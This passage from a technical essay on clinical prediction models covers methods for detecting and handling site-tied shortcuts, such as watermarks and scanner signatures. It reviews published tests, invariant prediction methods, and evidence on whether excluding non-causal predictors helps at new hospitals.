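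## Testing for shortcuts that the graph missed

A causal graph can miss shortcuts such as the cropping error that Pritha and colleagues found in their liver images. A team can still find some of them by testing the data before training and the model afterwards.

### Checks on the data

The simplest check is to train a classifier to identify the site from the predictors that remain after exclusion and editing. The classifier can score above chance even when no shortcut remains. In the earlier example, lung opacity alone distinguishes hospital A from hospital B with an AUC of 0.62, only because A has more sick patients.

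The team can avoid this false alarm by running the classifier separately among sick and healthy patients. Opacity is equally common in sick patients at both hospitals, so a classifier using it would have an AUC of 0.5 in that group, while one using a leftover watermark would still have an AUC of 1. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit of 20 detection methods, similarly defines a shortcut signal as any information about an attribute that remains in a model's representation once the target is known. Even this criterion is too broad for site-tied shortcuts. If sick patients at A are older than sick patients at B, age will help identify the hospital, but it may also be needed for stable predictions. The team has to find out which predictors the classifier used and decide from the graph whether to keep each one.

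The reverse check is to predict the outcome from information about the site or the machine, without the medical data. Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2025) did this in *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*. They trained neural networks to predict heart attacks from electrocardiograms recorded during 44,370 visits by patients with chest pain to eight Swedish hospitals. Just under 6% of the patients had a heart attack within 30 days. The researchers also trained a random forest on details of the recording machine, including its brand, software version, location and cart number. Its AUC was 0.495, no better than guessing, while the best network reached 0.85. Hospital variables alone had scored 0.89 in the hip-fracture data of Badgeley and colleagues.

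This is good evidence that recognising the machine would not have helped the networks, probably because the patients all came through the same emergency departments with the same complaint. But the check covers only what is recorded in the metadata, and it misses machines that change what a measurement means. Suppose two hospitals each have a disease rate of 20%, but one hospital's scanner adds 5 points to every density score. Knowing which scanner was used doesn't help predict the disease by itself, yet the same score means a lower risk at that hospital. A model that learns to recognise the scanner and adjust for it will have no suitable adjustment for a third scanner.

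With data from several sites, a team can look for such changes directly by comparing each predictor's link with the outcome. The raw comparison is often misleading, because differing disease rates change the risk for a patient with opacity even if the disease looks the same everywhere. Two comparisons are more useful:

- Add the site to a model that already contains the chosen predictors. If the set is stable, the site should not improve the predictions.
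- For a predictor that is an effect of the disease, compare its frequency among sick patients at each site, and then among healthy ones. If the frequencies match, a correction for the local disease rate should work.

Both comparisons test an independence that the graph implies. A graph usually implies many more, because two variables with no arrow between them should be independent once the analyst conditions on the right set of other variables. Fehr and colleagues used such tests when adding 13 arrows to their graph of cognitive impairment.

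Such tests can easily miss a real difference. Hospital A has 400 sick patients, of whom 320 (80%) have opacity, while B has only 50 sick patients. If 30 of those 50 (60%) have opacity, a standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.001, which is strong evidence that the hospitals differ. If 35 (70%) have it, the p-value is about 0.10, and most teams would conclude that the hospitals agree. False alarms are also common. If a graph leaves out 70 arrows, three or four tests at the usual 5% threshold will fail by chance on average, even if the graph is correct.

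Some missing arrows can't be tested. In the aspirin graph, no arrow joins aspirin and lung cancer, but the two are independent only among patients with the same smoking history, which nobody recorded. When a test does fail, it shows that the graph is wrong somewhere, but not which arrow to change.

### Scores within sites and at new sites

After training, the easiest test is to calculate the AUC separately at each site and compare it with the pooled AUC. In Zech and colleagues' study, this comparison showed how much of the pooled AUC of 0.931 came from telling hospitals apart. *Transfer learning for T-cell response prediction* applies the same idea in immunology. Its model predicts whether immune cells will respond to a peptide, a short fragment of protein. In its data, most peptides from one herpesvirus provoked a response and most from the vaccinia virus did not. Adjusting the evaluation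 for either the source of the peptide or the variant of the molecule that displays it to the immune cells lowered the AUC by 0.06, and adjusting for both lowered it by a further 0.07. For each virus, the model also tended to predict the more common result.

The drop shows that part of the pooled score came from separating groups. That part may still be useful, since some viruses may really provoke more responses than others. A within-site score also does not reveal shortcuts inside a site, such as the difference between wards and an emergency department.

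If the hospital has recorded the suspected shortcut, the team can give it to the model directly and see how much of the model's advantage remains. Nyström and colleagues did this with age and sex. One of their networks improved from an AUC of 0.793 to 0.852 when they first trained it to recognise age from other electrocardiograms. To check whether the network was merely inferring the patient's age, they combined each version's predictions with the patient's actual age and sex. The AUC became 0.814 without the age training and 0.850 with it. They conclude that age and sex were not shortcuts. Most of the improvement remained, but it shrank from 0.059 to 0.036, so about two fifths of it may have come from information already in the patient's record.

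A held-out-site test comes closest to real use. The team trains the model on all sites but one, tests it on the site left out, and repeats this for each site. The team should report calibration as well as the AUC, because a shortcut can distort the predicted risks without changing their ranking. A low score may be due to harder cases or different labels at the new site rather than a shortcut, and a model that relies on a shortcut may still score high if the new site shares it, as DeGrave and colleagues warned.

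Good results at a few hospitals are also weak evidence that a model will work at the next one. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting prediction models, states, "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model." Suppose a model would fail at 20% of all hospitals. The chance that it passes at three randomly chosen ones is 0.8³, or 51%. A team would need 14 passes in a row before that chance fell below 5%. Even this assumes that the hospitals are chosen at random, whereas developers usually test at hospitals that are willing to share data and may resemble their own.

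### Whether the model uses what it encodes

A classifier can often predict the site from a trained model's representation, as de Jong and colleagues found with pathology models, but this does not show that the model's predictions depend on the site. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) distinguish between whether a model encodes an attribute and whether its predictions depend on it. They studied age, but the same reasoning applies to site.

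They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on the NIH chest X-rays, and then trained a simple model to estimate age from each network's representation. Its average error was 11.9 years. Assigning everyone the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained specifically to predict age had an error of 6.4. The fluid networks had therefore learned something about age, although nobody had trained them to do so. Their test, called ShorT, works as follows:

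1. Add a second output to the network that predicts age from the same representation.
2. Vary how strongly this output affects training, so that some networks learn more about age and others are pushed to discard it. Brown and colleagues used 25 settings and trained five networks at each.
3. For every network, measure how well its representation predicts age and how much its error rates vary with the patient's age.
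4. Calculate the correlation between these two measurements.

If age is acting as a shortcut, networks that encode less of it should have errors spread more evenly across ages. A negative correlation in the table means that this was the case.

| Task and training data | Age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
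| Fluid, age gap deliberately widened | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Fluid, ages balanced | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne, skin photographs | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.07 |

The strongest evidence comes from networks that encoded age about equally well, with average errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of the patient's age among those trained on balanced data, and by 47% per decade among those trained on data with the widened gap. Measuring how well each network encoded age therefore could not have shown which ones relied on it.

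The acne result is less clear. Brown and colleagues found no significant correlation (−0.18) and concluded that something other than a shortcut made the errors uneven. But this correlation is close to the −0.22 that they counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data. The p-values depend on both the number of networks and the number of patients, so training more networks could have made the acne result significant. Brown and colleagues say that the test detects whether a shortcut is present, not how much it matters.

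A team could run the same test with the hospital in place of age, and measure performance at unseen hospitals instead of how even performance is across ages. Brown and colleagues did not try this. The test would work only if training could change how strongly the network encodes the hospital. In the liver audit, the scanner remained easy to identify after every change the researchers made, so there would have been little variation to correlate with performance.

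### Estimating performance without a new site

Most teams have no data from the hospitals where others will use their model. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to estimate the AUC there from the training data alone. They shuffle the pixels within each image at random, which destroys every shape but keeps the overall mix of light and dark. They do the same to the points of an electrocardiogram and to the words and letters of a text. Doctors can't interpret the result, so the researchers assume that a model that still predicts the diagnosis has learned from how the hospital acquired the data. They train one model normally and another on shuffled data, and calculate

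estimated AUC at a new site = normal AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5

If the shuffled model does no better than chance, its AUC is 0.5 and the estimate equals the normal score. Ong Ly and colleagues tested the formula on 13 datasets with 207,487 patients. These are six of their 11 comparisons, and the small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Training data → new data | Normal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimate | Actual AUC at new site |
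|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston → Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford → Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays, public collection → Toronto | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung CT, diagnostic → radiotherapy planning | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Electrocardiograms, Germany → Russia | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Discharge summaries, Boston → Toronto | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

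On average, the normal score was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. The second figure slightly understates the method's error because errors in opposite directions cancel; the average size of the 11 errors was 0.046. Guessing 0.70 every time would have been wrong by 0.056 on average, although nobody could have known beforehand that 0.70 was a good guess. For the model trained on Stanford's X-rays, the normal score was closer to the truth than the estimate at both new sites.

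The method assumes that whatever information survives shuffling does not help prediction at other sites. To check this, Ong Ly and colleagues tested the shuffled models on shuffled data from the new sites. The average AUC was 0.52, which supports the assumption. The exception was the electrocardiogram model, which scored 0.60 and whose estimate was also the furthest off. One condition it detected was thickened heart muscle, which can produce larger voltages at any hospital, and shuffling does not hide large voltages.

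The method also misses shortcuts that depend on shape or position, such as where a patient's shoulders appear in the image. For these, Ong Ly and colleagues suggest hiding the disease in other ways, such as blacking out the lungs. A high score on shuffled data shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the normal model used it. The method is most useful as a warning. If a model detects COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.80 from images with no recognisable anatomy, the team should find out why before trusting the 0.99.

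### Locating a shortcut in the image

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) present OSCAR, a method meant to find which parts of an image carry the shortcut. It compares three networks: the one under test, one trained to recognise the suspected attribute, and a "balanced" one trained to make the diagnosis from data in which the attribute and the diagnosis are unrelated. For each network, an attribution map estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction. The researchers divide the images into regions and rank the regions by typical importance to each network. They then calculate how closely the tested network's ranking matches the attribute network's, after removing whatever the balanced network's ranking can explain.

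One experiment used chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the diagnosis and the patient's sex as the attribute. When sex matched the diagnosis in 99.5% of training images, the correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. The correlation fell towards zero as the researchers balanced the data. A classifier could still predict sex from the first network's representation almost as well, with an AUC of 0.909 on balanced data compared with 0.924 on the most unbalanced data. This agrees with Brown and colleagues' finding that encoding an attribute is different from relying on it.

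Achara and colleagues also used the maps to reduce the influence of suspicious image regions on the trained network. On photographs of faces, where the network used gender to predict hair colour, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75%. On the X-rays, it rose from 26% to 30% with one network and fell from 35% to 33% with the other. The researchers think that signs of sex are spread across a chest X-ray, partly through the shadow of breast tissue. A scanner's signature is likely to be just as hard to suppress, but the team could at least tell from a map with no clear focus that cropping won't be enough.

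OSCAR needs aligned images and a balanced dataset for comparison. If the attribute is the site, balance means equal disease rates at every site, which is impossible when all the positives come from one site. The correlations may also look more certain than they are, because the significance test shuffles regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions in an attribution map usually have similar values. Like ShorT, OSCAR can test only an attribute that somebody has already suspected and recorded.

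### Can data replace causal knowledge?

Bellamy and colleagues claim that only causal knowledge can distinguish shortcuts from sound predictors, but they also expect invariant risk minimization to discard shortcuts even if nobody has described their causal structure.

Data is well suited to finding shortcuts when several sites share a predictor but use it differently. Suppose doctors at one clinic circle only the lesions that worry them in ink, and 60% of the circled lesions are melanomas. At another clinic, doctors circle every lesion, and 15% are melanomas. If the clinics' patients are otherwise alike, comparing these percentages is enough to show that the ink is a shortcut, without a graph or a dermatologist's advice.

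Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned this idea into a formal method in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. It tests whether each possible set of predictors has the same relationship with the outcome in all the available settings, and keeps only the predictors that appear in every set that passes. If the settings do not affect the outcome directly and no unmeasured cause interferes, the predictors it keeps are all direct causes of the outcome, with a probability that the researchers choose, such as 95%. The researchers do not need to know what differs between the settings. If the data are too uninformative to identify a cause, the method returns fewer predictors or none.

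That caution is less helpful for prediction. Imagine hospitals that differ only in their patients' ages and in how doctors mark images:

S → age → disease → opacity

S → mark ← disease

Age alone passes the test, and so do age and opacity together. Given enough data, every set that contains the mark fails. Only age appears in both passing sets, so the method returns age and drops opacity, a useful and stable predictor. A team that wants good predictions would instead choose the passing set that predicts best. But a set passes whenever the data don't show a difference, so with few patients, a set that contains a shortcut can pass too. The original method may then return fewer predictors, while the version for prediction is more likely to choose a shortcut. In the aspirin simulation by Subbaswamy and colleagues, a search of this kind usually kept unstable predictors even with plenty of data.

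Invariant risk minimization extends the idea to images, where nobody can list the predictors. As *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains, Arjovsky and colleagues introduced it in 2019. It looks for a representation Φ and a single classifier w that is the best possible classifier for that representation at every training site:

for every site e, w minimises the average error of w(Φ(image)) at e

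A representation that includes the ink would not qualify, because the best way to interpret ink differs between the clinics.

Later work found serious limits. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that, in a simple linear case, the method relies on some site-dependent features unless there are more training sites than such features. A scanner signature that affects 50 independent features would therefore require at least 51 sites. In the non-linear case, the method fails unless the training sites roughly cover all the sites that could occur, so it behaves much like ordinary training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives an example in which a simplified version of the method fails even though two sites contain enough information to find the right answer. Achara and colleagues point to growing evidence that the gains from such training methods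 do not always last when the data really change.

A more basic problem is that an invariance test can accept the watermark itself. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* defines invariance by comparing sites only at predictor values that occur at both. In the earlier example, hospital A marks every image and hospital B marks none. Images with opacity have an 84% risk at A and a 30% risk at B. Opacity alone fails the test because these risks differ. Opacity and the watermark pass together because no combination of their values occurs at both hospitals, so there is nothing to compare.

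The logic of Peters and colleagues' method would fail in the same way here. The watermark passes both alone and with opacity, while opacity fails without the watermark, so the method would report the watermark as a cause of COVID-19. The method's guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes that the hospital has no effect on the disease rate except through the predictors. Balancing the disease rates first would let opacity pass, but it would still give no reason to reject the watermark. A team can see the problem only if someone knows that another hospital may print a different watermark or none.

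Bellamy and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong about predictors that visibly change between the training sites, but right about hospitals that supplied no data. Even when a test finds a difference, someone may have to judge whether it matters. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes detection methods that show experts the features a model relies on and let them decide which ones are spurious.

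### What a reviewer should ask to see

The main guidelines for clinical prediction models cover only part of this. The *TRIPOD+AI Checklist* requires researchers to describe how they chose the initial predictors and whether they removed any before building the model. It also requires them to report how the test data differ from the training data in type of care, rules for including patients, outcome and predictors. But these are only reporting requirements, so a team could meet the first by writing that it used every available predictor, and could follow the whole checklist and still train a model on watermarks.

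PROBAST+AI, by Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), is a tool for judging the quality of prediction models and the risk that a study misstates their performance. It has 16 questions about development and 18 about evaluation, and predictors are one of its four subject areas. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that used the tool, the questions on predictors cover how they are defined and processed, and whether they are available when doctors need the prediction. A reviewer using those questions should notice when a triage model uses admission to intensive care as a predictor, but could easily miss a watermark, which is well defined and available as soon as the image is.

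Neither guideline requires a causal graph, so a reviewer who is worried about site-tied shortcuts has to ask for more.

| Ask for | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Deployment settings | The places and period in which people will use the model, and how they differ from the training sites |
| Causal graph | The site node, the unmeasured causes and a reason for each missing arrow |
| Exclusions | Every predictor removed or edited, with the path that made it unsafe, and a reason for keeping any predictor that the site node points to |
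| Checks on the data | How well the predictors identify the site among sick and healthy patients separately, how well metadata alone predict the outcome, and any independence test that failed |
| Tests of the model | AUC and calibration at each held-out site, for versions with and without the excluded predictors |

The reviewer also needs the number of positive cases at each held-out site. Zech and colleagues' Indiana scores were uncertain because Indiana had too few positive cases.

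## Whether exclusion improves predictions at new sites

In theory, a model that uses only the right predictors has a guaranteed limit on its error at any new site. In published tests on tabular data, however, models that use every available predictor have usually done at least as well. These results don't contradict the theory, because the guarantee concerns the worst possible site, which ordinary tests rarely include, and the largest test removed far more predictors than the site-tied shortcuts.

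### The worst-case guarantee

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the guarantee before testing whether it helps in practice. For models f that predict a target Y from predictors X, it is

error of the causal model at the new site ≤ min over f [ max over Q (average error of f in setting Q) ]

The causal model predicts Y from its direct causes, using the true relationship between them. Q is any setting where the model might be used. A model's worst-case error is its error in the setting where it does worst, and the right-hand side is the smallest worst-case error that any model can achieve. The causal model's error never exceeds this value.

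The guarantee holds if the predictors include every direct cause of Y, if those causes produce Y in the same way everywhere, and if new settings differ only through changes to the predictors. It covers changes of any size, which makes it strong but also conservative.

An invented example shows what this caution costs. A severity score Y equals a measured cause C plus random variation with a variance of 1. A blood test E equals Y plus measurement error, also with a variance of 1, plus an offset b that depends on the laboratory's analyser:

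C → Y → E ← S

At the training hospital, b is 0. A model that uses only C has a mean squared error of 1 at every hospital. A model that uses both predictors learns to average them, because the two are equally close to Y at the training hospital. Its mean squared error is 0.5 + b²/4.

| Offset at the new hospital | Error using C only | Error using C and the blood test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
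| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 6.75 |

The blood test improves predictions when the offset is below about 1.4. Above that, it makes them worse, and the error has no upper limit. If the offset could be anything, the safest choice would be to give the blood test no weight.

A real analyser's offset is limited, though. If it never exceeds 2 in either direction, the model with the lowest worst-case error gives the blood test a weight of one sixth and C a weight of five sixths. Its worst-case error is 0.83, which is lower than if the test were excluded. For a limit of B, the best weight for the test is 1/(2 + B²), which shrinks as B grows but never reaches zero. In this example, excluding the test entirely therefore minimises worst-case error only if the offset has no limit. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causes predict best in a new setting only after a strong shift.

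### Two policies that are easy to confuse

Keeping only causes of the target is a different policy from dropping only known site-tied shortcuts.

| Predictor | Keep only causes | Drop only known site-tied shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Age, where it affects the disease | Keep | Keep |
| Lung opacity, an effect of the disease | Drop | Keep |
| A hospital's watermark | Drop | Drop |
| Asthma, in pneumonia triage | Keep | Drop |

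The guarantee supports keeping only causes as predictors, which would leave almost nothing for diagnosing disease from an X-ray. Dropping known shortcuts is closer to using a causal graph to find a stable set of predictors. Evidence against keeping only causes is therefore little help in deciding whether to remove a watermark.

### Sixteen tasks, with and without non-causal predictors

Nastl and Hardt tested the policy of keeping only causes as predictors in 16 prediction tasks, using tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset groups its records into several "domains", such as schools, regions or types of health insurance. Nastl and Hardt trained models on some domains and tested them on another.

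The researchers sorted the predictors using published studies and a doctor's advice. A predictor counted as causal if it almost certainly affected the target and it was hard to argue that the target affected it. The wider "arguably causal" group also included predictors that affect the target but may be affected by it, and those with a plausible but uncertain effect. For diabetes, the causal predictors were sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people with diabetes have reason to change what they eat and insulin can make them gain weight. High blood pressure and heart disease were in neither group, because diabetes raises the risk of both.

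In the hospital tasks, the strict rule left very little.

| Task | All predictors | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, using methods from decision trees to neural networks. On all 16 tasks, models with every predictor had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new one. Models with only the arguably causal predictors came next, and models with only the causal predictors came last. On seven tasks, accuracy also fell significantly less in the new domain for models with every predictor than for models with only the causal ones.

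The strictly causal models did better on one measure in one task. Their accuracy in predicting death in hospital fell less than that of models with all predictors, but only because they predicted survival, the more common outcome, for almost everyone. Accuracy in the new domain was roughly 87% to 89% for every set of predictors, so it hardly distinguished a useful model from one that never predicts a death. Nastl and Hardt report that their overall findings also hold for balanced accuracy, which gives deaths and survivals equal weight.

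Five facts about a patient (age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight) unsurprisingly predict death less well than thousands of measurements from intensive care. Comparing all predictors with only the arguably causal ones is fairer, and on 15 of the 16 tasks the loss of accuracy in the new domain was indistinguishable between the two sets. But this comparison is a weak test when the sets are almost the same, as in the sepsis task, where they differ by a single predictor.

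The new domains were also often different patient groups rather than new sites. Models predicting death in hospital were trained on patients with other kinds of insurance and tested on patients with Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for older people. Diabetes models were tested on different racial groups from those they were trained on, and high blood pressure models were tested on people who were overweight or obese. There is no particular reason to expect a watermark or a local ordering habit to change between such groups.

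Two further results concern the narrower policy of dropping known shortcuts. Five of the tasks had predictors that were clearly effects of the target. Used alone, these predictors did extremely badly in the new domain on two of the tasks, yet adding them to the causes improved accuracy there on all five. An unstable predictor can therefore still be useful when combined with others. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of predictors for each task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set.

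The exceptions came from a task whose domains were schools. The models predicted whether a student would solve a problem in an online learning tool on the first attempt, and they did better at new schools without the predictor that recorded the skill being tested, such as rounding. The skill clearly affects whether a student gets the answer right, so a rule that keeps only causes would have kept this predictor. Nastl and Hardt could not explain the result. One possible explanation is that the skill's effect differs from school to school, in which case Bellamy and colleagues' definition would count it as a shortcut even though it is a real cause.

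Nastl and Hardt consider their results compatible with the theory because, they argue, its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind. One reason is that causes often work differently in different places. Smaller classes, for example, improved teaching in Tennessee but much less in California. Nastl and Hardt also suggest why using every predictor works. If domains differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best possible model in one domain is also the best in the others. On a causal graph, the full set of predictors is then already stable, so none need to be excluded.

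Nestor and colleagues trained models on intensive care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Performance dropped sharply when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. Grouping different records of the same measurement into one clinical concept before training prevented most of the drop without excluding any measurement.

### Hidden causes that differ between sites

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) explains Nastl and Hardt's results by hidden confounding, in which an unmeasured cause affects both the predictors and the target. If that cause is more common at some sites than at others, the relationship between the measured causes and the target differs between sites. Other predictors can then improve predictions by providing information about the unmeasured cause, even if they have no effect on the target.

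Suppose frailty raises the risk of death from 5% to 30%, but nobody records it. Walking aids are on record, and 80% of frail patients and 10% of the others use one:

S → frailty → death

frailty → walking aid

At the training hospital, 20% of patients are frail and 10% die. At a new hospital, 60% are frail and 20% die. A model that doesn't use the walking aid as a predictor gives everyone at the new hospital a 10% risk. A model that uses it predicts 21.7% for patients with an aid and 6.3% for the rest, an average of 14.3% at the new hospital. This still underestimates the death rate, but by 5.7 percentage points instead of 10. Keeping only causes of death as predictors would have excluded the walking aid and lost this improvement.

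Walking aids work as a stand-in only if hospitals record them in the same way. If the new hospital never recorded them, the model would give every patient a 6.3% risk, which is further from the truth than the estimate from a model that ignores walking aids. The walking aid would then be a shortcut tied to the site. Hidden confounding is therefore a good reason to keep non-causal predictors, except those that experts expect sites to record differently.

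Reddy and colleagues recommend learning how the relationship between predictors and target varies between settings. In one simulation, Y rose with a predictor X within every setting, but a model trained on the pooled data learned that Y fell as X rose. When the model was also given summaries of X for each setting, such as its average and spread, it learned the correct direction. Such summaries could be computed at a new site without any outcome data. Adding a stand-in for the hidden cause improved the predictions further.

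The researchers also compared the three groups of predictors on eight of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. The table gives average accuracy in the new domains.

| Training method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO, which minimises error in the worst-off group | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
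| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx, which penalises uneven error across settings | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the arguably causal predictors. Adding the remaining predictors raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points with the best method and slightly lowered it with three of the five methods. Each result is an average over five random configurations of a method, so careful tuning might change these small differences. The results suggest that excluding predictors with no plausible effect on the target barely reduces accuracy, but that keeping only the predictors that are certainly causes reduces it a lot.

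Reddy and colleagues' evidence for hidden confounding in these tasks is weaker. They measured how much information the setting adds about the outcome once the predictors are known, and reported 2.03 for hospital readmission. That is impossible because a yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information. Their three other measurements for the same task imply a value of about 0.08 (0.107 + 0.068 − 0.097). The relationship between the predictors and the outcome may still differ between settings, but by far less than the reported value implies. Different labelling rules would also produce such a change without any hidden cause.

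### Whether the tests contain harmful shifts

Excluding a shortcut can improve predictions at a new site only if the shortcut would have made them worse there. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argue that a dataset is a reliable test if the non-causal correlations reverse in the new setting or become much weaker relative to the noise. If the correlations stay strong and keep the same direction, a model that relies on them will score better than one that excludes them.

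To check whether shortcuts lower accuracy in a dataset's new setting, researchers train many models and compare each one's accuracy there with its accuracy in the familiar setting. If the models that are more accurate in the familiar setting are also more accurate in the new one, the dataset shows "accuracy on the line". Harmful shortcuts should weaken or reverse this pattern, because relying on them raises accuracy in the familiar setting and lowers it in the new one. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, examined leading benchmarks and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They recommend building tests around natural disruptions such as a pandemic.

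This objection is a good reason not to treat such benchmarks as proof that shortcuts are harmless. However, a benchmark chosen because shortcuts fail on it can show only which methods cope with a harmful shift, not how often hospitals will encounter one. The objection also does not fully explain Nastl and Hardt's results. On two tasks, variables caused by the target became very misleading but still improved accuracy when combined with the target's causes.

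Averages can also hide harm to particular patients. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect whether a chest X-ray showed an abnormal finding. The training images came from four collections and the test images from a fifth. Across all 71,433 test images, the correlation between accuracy on the four collections and accuracy on the fifth was 0.86. But the researchers found a subset of 55,000 test images, 77% of the total, in which the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the four collections tended to do worse on that subset. The other 16,433 images must therefore account for the positive correlation overall.

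Finding a subset with a negative correlation is less surprising because the researchers searched for one. They guarded against chance by choosing the images with one group of models and calculating the correlation with another. The correlation stayed negative when the two groups used different kinds of network, although its strength changed. Random subsets still had a positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the chosen images were not just the hardest ones. The researchers also used this method on tumour slides from two unseen hospitals and found negative correlations in subsets of 35,000 and 60,000 images, about 27% and 41% of the slides' images.

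Shortcuts are a plausible explanation, but some conditions may also have been labelled differently in the fifth collection. The models that had best learned how the first four collections were labelled would then do worse on the images labelled differently. The chosen X-rays differed from the rest in patients' sex and race, and in how often they showed medical devices or certain disorders of the lung lining. A hospital can use these differences to decide which patients to check separately, but they do not identify a predictor to remove. The study did not test whether removing anything would have helped.

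### Experiments with a known shortcut

Fewer studies have tested dropping a known shortcut, and most of them used shortcuts that researchers had planted. *I-SPEC*, Subbaswamy and Saria's study of intensive care deaths at three hospitals, comes closest to real use. Excluding a few unstable predictors slightly improved predictions at the other hospitals, but excluding every predictor that might differ between hospitals made them worse.

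*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) planted misleading correlations of varying strength in clinical data, then reversed them in the test data. Models trained the ordinary way did worse than chance when the correlation was extreme, because they relied on it completely. Training methods meant to find relationships that hold across sites clearly helped only in those extreme cases. Even then, their models did much worse than one trained on data without the planted correlation, a benchmark for how well a model could do if it ignored the shortcut.

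That gap is a strong argument for removing a shortcut before training if somebody can identify it. It is also an upper limit on the benefit, because removing the planted correlation loses no other information, while a real prescription or scanner trace usually carries some that is useful. In the imaging experiments, methods that worked well on planted marks had no clear benefit in the liver audit, where the differences came from real scanners.

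### Training or adapting the model at each site

Another policy is to keep the unstable predictors and let each hospital fit the model to its own data. Local equipment, habits and billing rules affect which tests staff order, when they order them and how they record the results. If almost every entry in a medical record depends partly on such things, excluding every unstable predictor would leave a model with very little to use.

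Local habits are also informative. A radiologist wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and a pathologist wants to know what led to the biopsy. A model that learns from the same circumstances may predict better at that hospital, as order priority and other hospital variables helped predict hip fractures at Mount Sinai. Excluding such predictors protects against failure at other hospitals, but it gives up this advantage at every hospital.

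Hospitals can adapt a model in several ways:

- Correct its predicted risks for the local disease rate.
- Continue training it on local records.
- Train one model on several hospitals' data with the hospital as a predictor, and extend the training whenever another hospital joins.
- Train a new model from local data alone.

Decades ago, Tim de Dombal, a pioneer of computer-aided diagnosis, compared probabilities of symptoms and diseases drawn from different hospitals. Probabilities from a hospital's own patients worked best at that hospital. Probabilities pooled from all the contributing hospitals worked almost as well, and much better than those borrowed from another hospital.

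In the blood-test example, data from fifty patients at a new hospital are enough to adapt the model, even without their outcomes. The average difference between the test and the cause C in these patients estimates the analyser's offset with a standard error of 0.2. Once this estimate is subtracted from the test result, the model with both predictors has an expected mean squared error of about 0.51 for new patients, compared with 1 for the model that excludes the test. This calculation assumes that the cause has the same relationship with severity at both hospitals. If that relationship also differs, the hospital needs outcome data to adapt the model.

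The main difficulty with local training is collecting enough outcomes. A hospital with 1,000 patients and a disease rate of 5% has only 50 cases, far too few for most neural networks. If the model predicts outcomes two years ahead, the hospital would have to wait two years for its first complete records. Each local version also needs its own evaluation, and a hospital that changes its scanners or prescribing rules may have to start again. A shortcut that works at one hospital today can fail there next year, so developers who train locally still need to ask what might change.

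Developers can reduce these drawbacks by adapting only the part of a model that deals with local equipment. De Fauw and colleagues built a system that decides whether patients with retinal disease need a specialist. One network turns an eye scan into a map of the tissue layers, and a second network makes a recommendation from the map. On images from a different type of scanner, the system's error rate rose from 5.5% to 46%. Retraining only the first network on images from the new scanner reduced the error rate to about 3%. The second network did not need retraining because a map of the retina means the same thing whichever scanner produced it.

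This approach requires that people can specify what the map should contain and label enough examples. They can do this for layers of tissue, but it is much harder for the many unrecorded facts behind a hospital's blood tests and prescriptions. Where the approach works, it keeps the medical information that exclusion would discard and avoids retraining the whole system.

### The missing comparison

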